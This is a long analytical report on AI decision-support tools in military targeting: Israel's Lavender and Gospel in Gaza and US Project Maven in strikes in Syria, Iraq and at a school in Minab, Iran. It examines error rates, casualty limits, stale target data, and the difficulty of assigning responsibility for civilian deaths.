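Gospel draws on intercepted messages, satellite images and other data. One algorithm, for example, searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide ground dug up to bury rockets. An analyst can check the algorithm's findings against the same photographs.

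Lavender's suggestions are harder to check. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes the probable technique, positive unlabelled learning. Developers give the program data about people the army already considers militants, and it looks for others who resemble them. Officers then choose the score above which someone becomes a possible target. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant can raise a person's score, and so can changing phones or addresses often, which many civilians do when fleeing bombs.

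The IDF told the Guardian in April 2024 that Lavender was "simply a database", and that it did not use artificial intelligence to predict whether a person was a terrorist. But in a 2023 lecture, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The New York Times' sources described Lavender as a database of phone numbers and addresses. Soldiers may have used the name for both the database and the scores, but the lecture is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial that it used AI for such predictions.

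### How a suggestion became a strike

Under the army's procedure, an intelligence analyst checks each suggestion from the software against the underlying sources and decides whether the person or object meets the legal definition of a target. An authorised intelligence officer must agree. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, subject to precautions and a proportionality judgement.

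*‘Lavender’* (2024), published jointly by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, describes a much shorter process for low-ranking militants. Its sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They said that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the AI system Lavender was right about a person's affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the raw intelligence. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people.

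A senior officer, "B.", said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, listening to check that the voice was male, because the armed groups had no women in their military wings. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Tracking software then detected when the man came home, and the air force could bomb the house if the estimated number of civilians was within the limit.

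The 20 seconds covered only the target's identity. B. said the strike still depended on a separate check of collateral damage. Not every unit worked this way. The Washington Post's sources said vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. They said the number of pieces of human intelligence required to confirm a Lavender prediction dropped from two to one at the start of the war, and some soldiers in the Gaza division skipped confirmation altogether. Three officers told Kingsley that their units treated a man as a confirmed militant if Lavender listed him, while others required a recording of the man talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The 20-second figure is best read as one officer's account of his own work, but the Post and the Times both found others who described checks almost as cursory.

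It is also unclear how long this lasted. One of the six officers said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after a week or two, to save bombs. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved the Lavender lists only two weeks into the war. Another said the permissive casualty limits applied for most of his service.

### What a 10 percent error rate means

If the 10 percent error rate is accurate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were marked wrongly. This figure does not measure how many people were killed by mistake, because the air force never attacked many of those on the list.

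The true error rate may well have been higher. The test checked whether the people sampled were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's police and civil defence, whereas the law allows attacks on members of its armed wing and on people taking a direct part in the fighting. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. The test was also done at one score, so it is little guide to accuracy at lower ones. B. said that on days with too few targets, officers lowered the required score, which brought in more police and civil defence workers.

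The military could bomb the wrong person even when Lavender had correctly named a militant. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or somebody else, who was then bombed in his place. A check for a male voice would not catch this mistake if the phone's new user was also male.

One of the officers who defended the system argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an analyst's time. B. trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". B.'s concern about angry soldiers is reasonable, but a score cannot replace the duty to verify that each person is a lawful target.

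### Counting residents by their phones

In earlier wars, officers spent a long time establishing who was inside a house. In this one, they often relied on a simple calculation, as 17 soldiers and officials told the Times. The army divided Gaza into 620 districts and compared phone and Wi-Fi use in each with prewar levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. It then assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its district:

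estimated occupants = prewar residents of the building × share of the district's residents still present

If half the district had left, a house that used to hold ten people counted as five.

Some documentary evidence supports this. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the army's evacuation website, apparently published by mistake. The data included, for each of 620 blocks, population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census, information about civilian movements and a running total of attacks. Human Rights Watch could not confirm exactly how the army used the data.

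The calculation fails when people don't leave at an even rate. On 16 November 2023, Israel bombed a three-storey house in Zeitoun, on the edge of Gaza City, while trying to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If a quarter of the district's residents had remained, the model would have put four people in the house. Two surviving brothers told the Times that relatives had moved in, bringing the number inside to 52, and that at least 42 died. Phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so even a search for the residents' phones might have found nobody.

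This error tends to make the estimate too low, since people who flee one house usually crowd into another. US forces use density tables with deliberately high figures, so an uncorrected American estimate would at least tend to be too high.

A soldier described another version of the method to The Washington Post. His unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, and the software showed a green light for any with 25 percent occupancy or less, which was enough to pass the building to a commander. In a block that once housed 80 people, 25 percent occupancy would mean 20 people were still there. The soldier objected that the count did not account for dead phone batteries or children without phones.

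The estimates were often old by the time of the strike. In mid-November 2023, the air force attacked a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad, an armed group allied with Hamas, seven hours after anyone had last checked where he was. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

From November, officers from the US Joint Special Operations Command repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was badly inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use more drone surveillance, according to internal assessments described by the Times, but little or nothing changed for at least several weeks. Comparing estimates with actual deaths would have exposed the problem. But +972 Magazine reports that the six officers said the army had dropped its usual post-strike checks when the target was a junior militant, so they did not know how many civilians had died or even whether the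 target had been killed.

### The order of 7 October

The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped vet, approve or strike targets. Its reporters also reviewed dozens of military records and verified the orders with officers who knew their contents. The limits changed as follows:

| Date | Rule on civilians at risk |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier wars in Gaza | Often none; sometimes up to 5 per strike; rarely 10 or more |
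| 7 October 2023, 1 p.m. | Mid-ranking officers may risk up to 20 per strike, even for the lowest-ranking fighters |
| 8 October, 10:50 p.m. | All strikes together may endanger up to 500 a day |
| 10 October | The leadership removes the daily limit |
| 5 November | Officers need special permission to risk more than 10 for a low-ranking militant who poses no imminent threat |
| Late January 2024 | Officers need special permission for nearly all strikes above 10, except against the most senior Hamas commanders |

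Under the October rules, officers needed senior commanders' approval only if the target was near a sensitive site such as a school or clinic. In the war against Islamic State, by contrast, Peter Gersten had to ask the head of US Central Command for authority to risk 15 civilian lives.

The same order made warning shots optional. In 2014, the air force telephoned neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile before it bombed the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, and nobody died. On 10 October 2023, it gave no warning before it bombed a house he was visiting. The strike killed him and 20 members of his family, according to his brother.

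+972's sources gave similar figures, with a limit of 15 or 20 civilians for a junior militant, although B. said it fell to five for a time. The limit rose with the target's rank. They said the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a battalion or brigade commander, and one source said about 300 were authorised for Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander whom Israel killed on 17 October 2023. Four officers told the Times that strikes endangering more than 100 civilians needed approval from senior generals or sometimes politicians. For these strikes, at least, someone senior probably accepted the deaths.

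Michael Schmitt, a law professor at West Point, warned that mid-ranking officers might read the daily figure of 500 as a quota. Military officials called the figure a precaution to cap the number of strikes.

### What the army says

In a statement from June 2024, last updated in October 2026, the IDF call "completely false" the claims that AI selects targets on its own and that the army uses these tools to strike unlawfully. They say that Gospel suggests places for an analyst to research and that Lavender organises existing intelligence. According to the IDF, neither tool can be the only basis for identifying a target, and being listed in Lavender does not make a person a target. They argue that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

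The army also says that commanders assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, "and not categorically", using all reasonably available information. It told the Guardian that most of its munitions were precision-guided, that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive harm, and that Hamas endangers civilians by operating from homes, hospitals and schools. It denied outright having any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It told the Times that superiors would have overruled an analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

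| Question | Documents | Unnamed officers | The army |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Did software rate people as likely militants? | Slides from the 2023 lecture describe such a tool | Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 | Denies it |
| Did analysts check each target? | – | It varied, and sometimes they checked only that the target was male | Yes, and an intelligence officer had to approve |
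| How many civilians could a strike risk? | Orders set a limit of 20, later 10 for some targets | 15 or 20 for junior militants, over 100 for some commanders | Confirms that the rules changed after 7 October |
| How did officers estimate occupancy? | Website data cover 620 blocks | They reduced the prewar figure by the district's evacuation rate | Cites a variety of methods, but did not answer the Times' questions about the model |

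The army's reply mostly describes what its procedures require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did. Both accounts could be accurate if units ignored the procedures under pressure. Five officers said their superiors encouraged many of them to propose a set number of targets each day. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI, a British defence institute, concluded that the evidence suggested the tools were meant more for speed than for accuracy.

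The order is the best-supported part of these accounts, because the evidence for it includes records as well as interviews and the army accepts that its rules changed. The evidence for the 20-second check is much weaker.

### Who decided that 20 deaths were acceptable

As under the American threshold, an officer authorised to risk 20 civilians still had to judge whether killing a particular fighter justified, say, 18 deaths. If officers did this every time, the order only moved the proportionality judgement to a lower rank, as the army's reply implies. "A.", who worked in a target operations room, said they did not, and that "the principle of proportionality did not exist". If A. is right, the closest thing to a proportionality judgement was setting the limit at 20 before anyone knew who the target was or who lived with him.

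Suppose a lieutenant colonel approves the bombing of a junior militant's home, with an estimate of 14 civilian deaths. In an earlier war, the officer probably would not have had the authority to do this. The strike record correctly lists the target, the estimate and the officer's name, but not who decided that an officer of this rank could accept 14 civilian deaths for a target of so little value. The Times attributes the order granting that authority to Israel's "military leadership", without naming anyone.

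The record might also omit others who shaped the outcome, such as whoever approved the use of Lavender's lists or set its cutoff score for the day. These people were not always senior. One source told +972 Magazine that he had added about 1,200 targets to the home-tracking system "totally of my own accord" because the number of attacks had fallen. The commander named in the record might not have known that software was involved. A former senior official told The Washington Post that intelligence reports for top commanders did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human source's.

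There is a reasonable case for such an order. Israel's leaders feared a second invasion, from Lebanon, and no general could have personally reviewed thousands of strikes. A written limit also leaves evidence of what the leadership was willing to accept, unlike an unwritten understanding. But the emergency explains the need to delegate better than the size of the limit. It is hard to see why the military would accept up to 20 civilian deaths to kill a low-ranking fighter asleep at home, when in earlier wars it had usually accepted none.

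In a criminal case, an officer who expected 14 deaths could not use Georg Klein's defence that he expected none. But the officer who approved the Malaka strike might have a similar defence, because the model's estimate would have been only a handful of deaths.

The people who issued the order are harder to prosecute because they did not choose the targets. A prosecutor would have to connect the order to particular criminal attacks or rely on command responsibility. The repeated warnings about the occupancy model would then matter as evidence of what superiors knew, since the warnings went on for weeks while the strikes continued. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch made the general point to +972 Magazine that how an army uses these systems comes down to "human decisions". Responsibility is hard to assign because several people made those decisions, at different ranks and times.

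### What investigations have produced

The army reviews suspected violations mainly through its General Staff Fact-Finding Assessment Mechanism, set up in 2014. This body establishes the facts of what the IDF call "exceptional operational incidents". Commanders can use its findings for discipline, and the Military Advocate General, the army's chief legal officer, uses them to decide whether military police should open a criminal investigation.

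*Israel's military 'justice' system is working exactly as intended* (2026), by Dan Owen of the Israeli human rights group Yesh Din, argues that this extra stage gives evidence time to disappear. Over nearly a decade before October 2023, the army referred 664 incidents in Gaza to the mechanism, and 41 of them (6 percent) led to criminal investigations. The low rate does not prove that the reviews were poor, since many strikes that kill civilians are lawful, but Owen also found very long delays.

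By December 2024, nobody had faced charges over the air campaign. The army had dismissed two officers over a drone strike in April 2024 that killed seven workers from the charity World Central Kitchen, whom the officers had mistaken for militants.

On 19 August 2026, the army announced decisions in five cases. It opened criminal investigations into the killing of five-year-old Hind Rajab, her relatives and two paramedics in January 2024, and into the killing of 15 medical and rescue workers in March 2025. It found no basis for a criminal investigation of the World Central Kitchen strike or of two attacks on staff of Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). MSF's *Gaza* (2026) condemned the decision on the two MSF cases, in which four people died. Reports differ on whether disciplinary action is under way. Israel Hayom (2026) wrote that the army was still considering disciplinary measures in one of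 the three closed cases, while The Jerusalem Post reported two disciplinary probes.

The Post also wrote that 150 cases were under criminal investigation. This appears to be a mistake, because the army's statement gives about 150 as the number of incidents with a completed factual review. PBS News' *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* reports that the statement did not mention many other well-known cases, including the hospital strikes that killed five journalists in August 2025.

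Neither of the new criminal investigations concerns the bombing of a house. The mechanism is poorly suited to examining the order of 7 October because it reviews incidents that went wrong. A strike that killed 18 civilians under a limit of 20 went as planned, so nobody would have an obvious reason to call it exceptional.

Owen counts two soldiers convicted of harming Palestinians since the war began. Itay Offir, the Military Advocate General, has since said that the army indicted a "fair number" of soldiers over their conduct in Gaza. When The Jerusalem Post published *IDF indicted a 'fair number' of soldiers over Gaza conduct*, the army had not clarified how many soldiers it had indicted, or whether the charges were for violence, theft or breaking the rules of engagement.

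These numbers also matter for the International Criminal Court, which is meant to step in only when a state is unwilling or unable to deal with alleged crimes itself. Israel cites its own investigations as a reason for the court to stay out. In March 2026, Offir dropped charges against soldiers accused of abusing a Palestinian detainee. Writing about that decision in *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case*, Shany and Cohen (2026) warned that the small number of prosecutions would greatly complicate Israel's argument unless the army took robust action in other cases (passage reprinted by the blog Global Military Justice Reform, 2026). The two criminal investigations of August came five months after Offir dropped the charges.

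## US strikes supported by Maven: Syria 2019, Iraq 2024 and Minab 2026

The US military has used AI to help find targets since December 2017, when Project Maven's software reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia. The Pentagon has rarely disclosed which strikes the software supported. Most of what the public knows comes from journalists, who have examined an attack on a vehicle near Barisha, Syria, in 2019, a round of strikes in Iraq in 2024, and the destruction of a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026.

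### What Maven combines and proposes

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to have computers search drone video for people and vehicles. Google was the first technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir replaced it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars and The Intercept, distinguishes between two things now called Maven. One is a set of algorithms trained on drone footage and other images to recognise objects. The other is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform, which combines feeds from drones, radar and satellites with written reports in one display.

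While the United States was planning its attack on Iran, Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) adds that Maven helped choose the weapons. Its tools can also assess a strike's results.

Part of the American version of Maven ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, but officials told The New York Times (2026) that it does not directly create targets and instead works with Maven to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. These accounts may differ partly in wording, since a point of interest becomes a proposed target once an officer accepts it. By March 2026 the administration was replacing Claude after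 a dispute over Anthropic's refusal to allow its use in fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

People still have to vet and approve the targets, whatever their origin. A three-star officer usually gives the approval, or someone more senior if the target is sensitive. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in March that people would always make the final decision about what to attack and when. He also said AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

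Much less is public about what Maven stores, including whether it keeps, for each strike, its suggestion, the data behind it and any changes analysts made before a commander saw it. A platform of this kind could easily keep such a log, but the log would be of little use to an investigator unless someone had connected it to the record of the strike.

In March 2026 the Pentagon moved to make Maven a program of record, which would give it permanent status and its own place in the budget. Developments Today's *A Strike That Changed the Debate* reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg required every service to adopt it by September. Officials reportedly reasoned that targeting in the Iran campaign, even counting Minab, was better than it would have been without Maven. They may be right, but the Pentagon has published no comparison that would let others check the claim.

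### Accuracy and scale

The best-known accuracy figures for Maven come from early versions of its image-recognition software. According to Pentagon data first published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. A Ukrainian drone developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting still detects fewer than half of the targets at the front because the rest are camouflaged.

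These figures are now out of date, and they measure only how often the software recognised what was in a picture. They don't cover the problem at Minab, which was whether a building that Maven found in a military database was still a military building.

The Iran war was by far the largest known use of Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. By July, according to Axios, Cooper had told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

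A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Planners had prepared many of the targets long before, so this rate doesn't measure how long a commander spent on each. The Israeli army said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. But planners added hundreds of locations in the last weeks before the attack, and three people familiar with US vetting told the Washington Post that older targets may not have received a fresh check. The speed of the first day therefore depended on checks that staff should have completed earlier.

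### Barisha: a vehicle that nobody had noticed

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, a 35-year-old farm labourer named Barakat was on his way home from an olive press with two friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. American helicopters attacked their vehicle, killing both friends. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

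In 2026, Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* first made AI's role in the attack public. Most of the surveillance that night covered the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

If this is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and an accuracy test of the kind the Pentagon ran would count that as a success. But detecting a vehicle does not show who is inside or whether they are a threat. The commander had to judge that during a raid, with most of the cameras pointing elsewhere. If Maven had not brought the vehicle to his attention, the three men might have driven home unnoticed.

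The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Nobody outside the military knows whether either review considered what drew the commander's attention to the vehicle. Barakat did not know that software was involved, so he could hardly have raised the question.

### Somalia: did civilian harm fall after Maven arrived?

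One strike cannot show whether Maven makes targeting better or worse overall, so Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where US forces had been fighting al-Shabaab and other armed groups for more than a decade. Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Colin Carroll, who led the software's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

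*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the version in The Intercept, compares civilian harm before and after Maven's introduction and reports that civilian deaths rose. It also draws the more modest conclusion that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

The modest conclusion is much safer, because the rules for US strikes in Somalia and the number of strikes changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump declared parts of the country an area of active hostilities, which freed commanders from some of the Obama administration's restrictions on strikes. Later that year he replaced those restrictions altogether. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. More strikes under looser rules would probably have killed more civilians even without AI.

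A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes in the same months that did not. Nobody outside the military can do this, because the military has not declassified how many strikes the algorithms supported, let alone which ones. The same secrecy prevents the Pentagon's supporters from showing that Maven saved lives. A dramatic cut in civilian deaths might show in the totals, but the change in policy could easily mask a moderate benefit or harm.

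### Iraq 2024: no record of whether AI was used

On 2 February 2024 US aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, in retaliation for a drone attack that killed three American soldiers in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped find targets for these strikes. Officials are rarely so direct about the use of AI in a particular operation.

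The strikes in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a student. When investigators later asked whether AI had contributed to the strike that killed him, the US military said it could not establish whether it had used AI in a specific strike.

The two statements are compatible. Moore could know that analysts had used the software to prepare the operation without knowing which of the 85 targets it had found. An analyst might see a suggestion from Maven, confirm it with other intelligence and enter the target in the usual way, and from then on it would look like any other target. But the answer means that neither al-Rawi's family nor the military can find out whether software had any part in his death. The military also cannot compare the results of strikes with and without AI, except perhaps by asking the people involved what they remember.

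### Minab: the deaths

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). The strike came about an hour after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, while parents were arriving to take their children home. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose sons aged seven and eight were killed, told the Washington Post that he was waiting for them at the door when the first missile hit.

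The most reliable estimates put the death toll at just over 150. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). O'Connor's figures, from late November, are 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media first reported at least 175 deaths and later 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. A separate UN communication in July mentioned reports of at least 168 deaths but did not present this as a final count.

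There is little doubt that the US carried out the attack. The UN mission found that two cruise missiles from a US strike hit the school. Munitions experts who studied a video of the attack identified a Tomahawk hitting a nearby building. The Tomahawk is a US Navy cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has. President Trump nevertheless suggested that Iran might have been responsible. Cooper later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, the closest the military has come to publicly admitting responsibility.

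### Ten-year-old target data

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images, many of them available to anyone, show how this changed.

| Date | What the images or records showed |
| --- | --- |
| 2013 | The building and the base were in one compound |
| 2015 to early 2016 | A wall divided them, and the school had separate entrances |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth |
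| 2018 | Painted walls, playground markings and a football pitch |
| 2019 | A US analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a separate tool |
| February 2026 | The US target database still listed the site as an IRGC facility |

The listing was therefore about ten years out of date. The analyst's note might have corrected it, but the tool that held the note was not connected to the main database, according to The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times investigation. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that officials kept revalidating the school as a military target for years afterwards. If so, whoever revalidated it either did not check recent images or did not recognise the playground in them.

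The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains this database. Each location has a number, and one organisation is responsible for keeping its information current. For Minab this was probably either the DIA or Central Command's own intelligence staff, according to a person who knows the process. The published rules for collateral damage estimates set a 90-day limit on the age of imagery. If staff followed that limit, somebody had a recent picture of the site before the strike, but it isn't publicly known what estimate anyone made for Minab.

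Even a careful collateral-damage estimate could have left out the pupils, because the standard method usually excludes a target's own occupants. Staff who believed the school was an IRGC building would have counted civilians in nearby buildings but not the pupils inside.

### Who ignored the warnings, and who approved the target

CNN's reporting in July made it harder to believe that the outdated listing was an honest mistake by people who had no reason to doubt it (summarised in Just Security's *Early Edition*, 2026). Three sources said that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence about potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and approved strikes anyway, including the one on the school. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

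The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that these warnings were repeated alerts to recheck the intelligence, built into the platform staff use to develop targets. None of the accounts names the commanders or establishes how specific the warnings were. An alert on the entry for the school would have been a strong reason to stop. If the same alert appeared on thousands of entries, commanders may have treated it as routine, but a database with thousands of entries that need checking is a poor basis for a bombing campaign.

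The person who approved the school as a target is also unknown. The usual procedure suggests it was a three-star commander, but this is only an inference. David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but he did not identify anyone. He is very likely right, since nobody has reported otherwise.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building. The crime requires intent, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove it against an individual who sincerely believed that the building belonged to the IRGC. The bypassed warnings suggest that commanders knew the data might be wrong, which is more serious than ignorance, but they do not show that anybody knew the building was a school. To settle that, investigators would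 need to know exactly what the approving officer saw on the screen.

### The investigation that the Pentagon has not released

According to Associated Press (2026), the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Within a week, the first two stages of the standard strike damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. A source told CNN that officials "knew within days" how the mistake had happened.

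The third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the DIA almost always conducts this stage after a notable strike, but this time nobody ordered it. One source attributed the omission to "damage control". A year earlier, a DIA assessment of this kind had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job. But a US official told CNN that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage, because agencies that might have contributed to the error should not examine it themselves.

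The official's reason is a good one, but it does not explain Central Command's handling of the independent investigation. A general from outside the command, whom the Pentagon has not named, led the investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. Central Command then kept the report. The same official told CNN that the delay was due to a need to look further into failures that went back years. Central Command also let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information.

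In July, Kaine asked Hegseth who else had to review and sign off on the Minab school report. That summer, Trump told Fox News that he did not think there could be "a conclusive report". In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, the Minab report had been almost finished for months, but Hegseth's advisers had told staff that it would not be published until after the elections on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

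### Did AI cause the error?

No public evidence shows that AI created the mistake. The wrong entry was in the database long before Maven could have read it, and people had failed to correct it. However, anonymous officials have said that Maven passed the error on and that some staff trusted it to catch such errors. The Pentagon has released nothing that would confirm or refute these claims.

In March, most officials played down the role of AI. They told The New York Times that the strike probably resulted from a common human error rather than new technology. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* relied on sources who agreed. A former senior defence official told the Washington Post that the United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades and that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list.

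In September, Bloomberg reported that, according to people involved in the internal review, Maven had taken the site from the military's records and recommended it for attack on the first day, and some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's investigation and reports that some staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do. The headline goes too far, because the Pentagon has not publicly assigned blame and Bloomberg's sources described several causes.

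Another cause was the loss of specialists. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such specialist looked at the site before the strike. Staff also had much less time. With Maven, they put together lists of proposed targets in minutes, work that had taken hours in earlier wars.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. This may well describe accurately how the product worked in February. But it also means that some users expected a check that Palantir says the product was never meant to provide. Somebody at Central Command or in the Pentagon's Maven office should have made sure those users knew this.

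The accounts from CNN and Bloomberg partly conflict. In one, commanders overrode warnings about old data, while in the other, staff relied on Maven for such warnings and it gave none. Both can be true if the warnings were in a different system or if different people saw them. If Maven displayed the warnings, the claim that it failed to do so is wrong, and commanders bear much more responsibility. The people who spoke to reporters also had reasons to blame the software or their superiors.

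The Minab strike could plausibly have happened without AI. The site was probably on an old list, the commanders were in a hurry, and US forces had made comparable mistakes before Maven, including the attack on the hospital in Kunduz in 2015. Crootof (2026) places Minab among these mistakes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*. Maven plausibly increased the number of old targets that commanders could attack in one day, and so the number that somebody had to recheck in time. Larry Lewis, the civilian-harm researcher who co-wrote the Joint Staff's 2010 study, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody had challenged, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks "can speed up that type of error".

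Central Command, Palantir and the Maven office have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which relays another Bloomberg report. Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, point out inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. With these changes, it might well have detected the playground at Minab. But Maven still can't correct the authoritative database. If it flags a doubtful entry, a person has to change it, or the same building may return on the next list.

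### A record of the approver and a record of the software

In none of the three cases can the public find out both who approved the strike and exactly what the software contributed.

| Strike | Who approved it | What the software contributed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Barisha, 2019 | A ground commander, unnamed | It detected the vehicle, according to a book published seven years later |
| Iraq, 2024 | Not public for the strike that killed al-Rawi | The military says it cannot establish this |
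| Minab, 2026 | Unknown; usually a three-star commander | It recommended the site, according to unnamed officials |

Who approved a strike and what Maven showed that person are separate pieces of information. If the Pentagon published the name of the officer who approved the school at Minab as a target, with the time of the approval, the public would know who had to answer for the decision, but not whether Maven had recommended the site, how old the data on the screen were, or whether the officer had dismissed an alert. Those details are needed to distinguish a commander who ignored a clear warning from one who received a list in which the school looked like any other IRGC building, and the law treats these two commanders very differently.

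A full log of the software might show that Maven recommended the site, when it did so and how old the entry it used was, but not who decided that the entry was good enough. Palantir could then blame the data, the DIA could blame the users, and the users could blame Maven, as they have more or less done already.

Evidence of the software's part is also easier to lose. An officer can testify about an approval years later, but a system that has changed dozens of times since February will no longer give the same output. Investigators can repeat what it did on the first day of the war only if somebody preserved the old version and the data it used.

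At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions that AI supports (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, similarly told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window in which to review the intelligence behind a target. Both criticisms are compatible with Cooper's assurance that humans always make the final decision. Someone almost certainly approved the strike on the school, and several members of Congress have since proposed laws on how the military should document such approvals.

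## Rules and bills that would require a named commander

Neither the published US rules on collateral damage nor the Pentagon's rules on AI make the approving officer's name a standard entry in the strike record. In June 2026 three senators introduced separate bills on human responsibility for military AI. Only one would require a commander's name in the records, and the way it defines that commander could easily lead to the wrong officer being named.

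### Why the existing rules fit weapons better than software

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomy is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when those weapons use force. American officials have long treated "appropriate" as flexible. For example, a ship's defensive gun may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so the captain exercises judgment mostly in deciding whether to switch the gun on. The directive therefore does not require a person to approve or sign for every shot.

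The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected, as most homing missiles do. Maven fits neither definition well, because it recommends a target, an officer approves it, and a separate weapon carries out the attack.

The directive's semi-autonomous category includes functions such as pointing out possible targets to an operator and ranking them, which is an argument for covering such software. But these functions have to belong to a weapon system, and a platform at a headquarters does not engage targets. Under the directive, a strike that Maven recommended and a general approved looks like an ordinary human decision. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark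 of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called a proposal to extend the directive to planning software a "big change".

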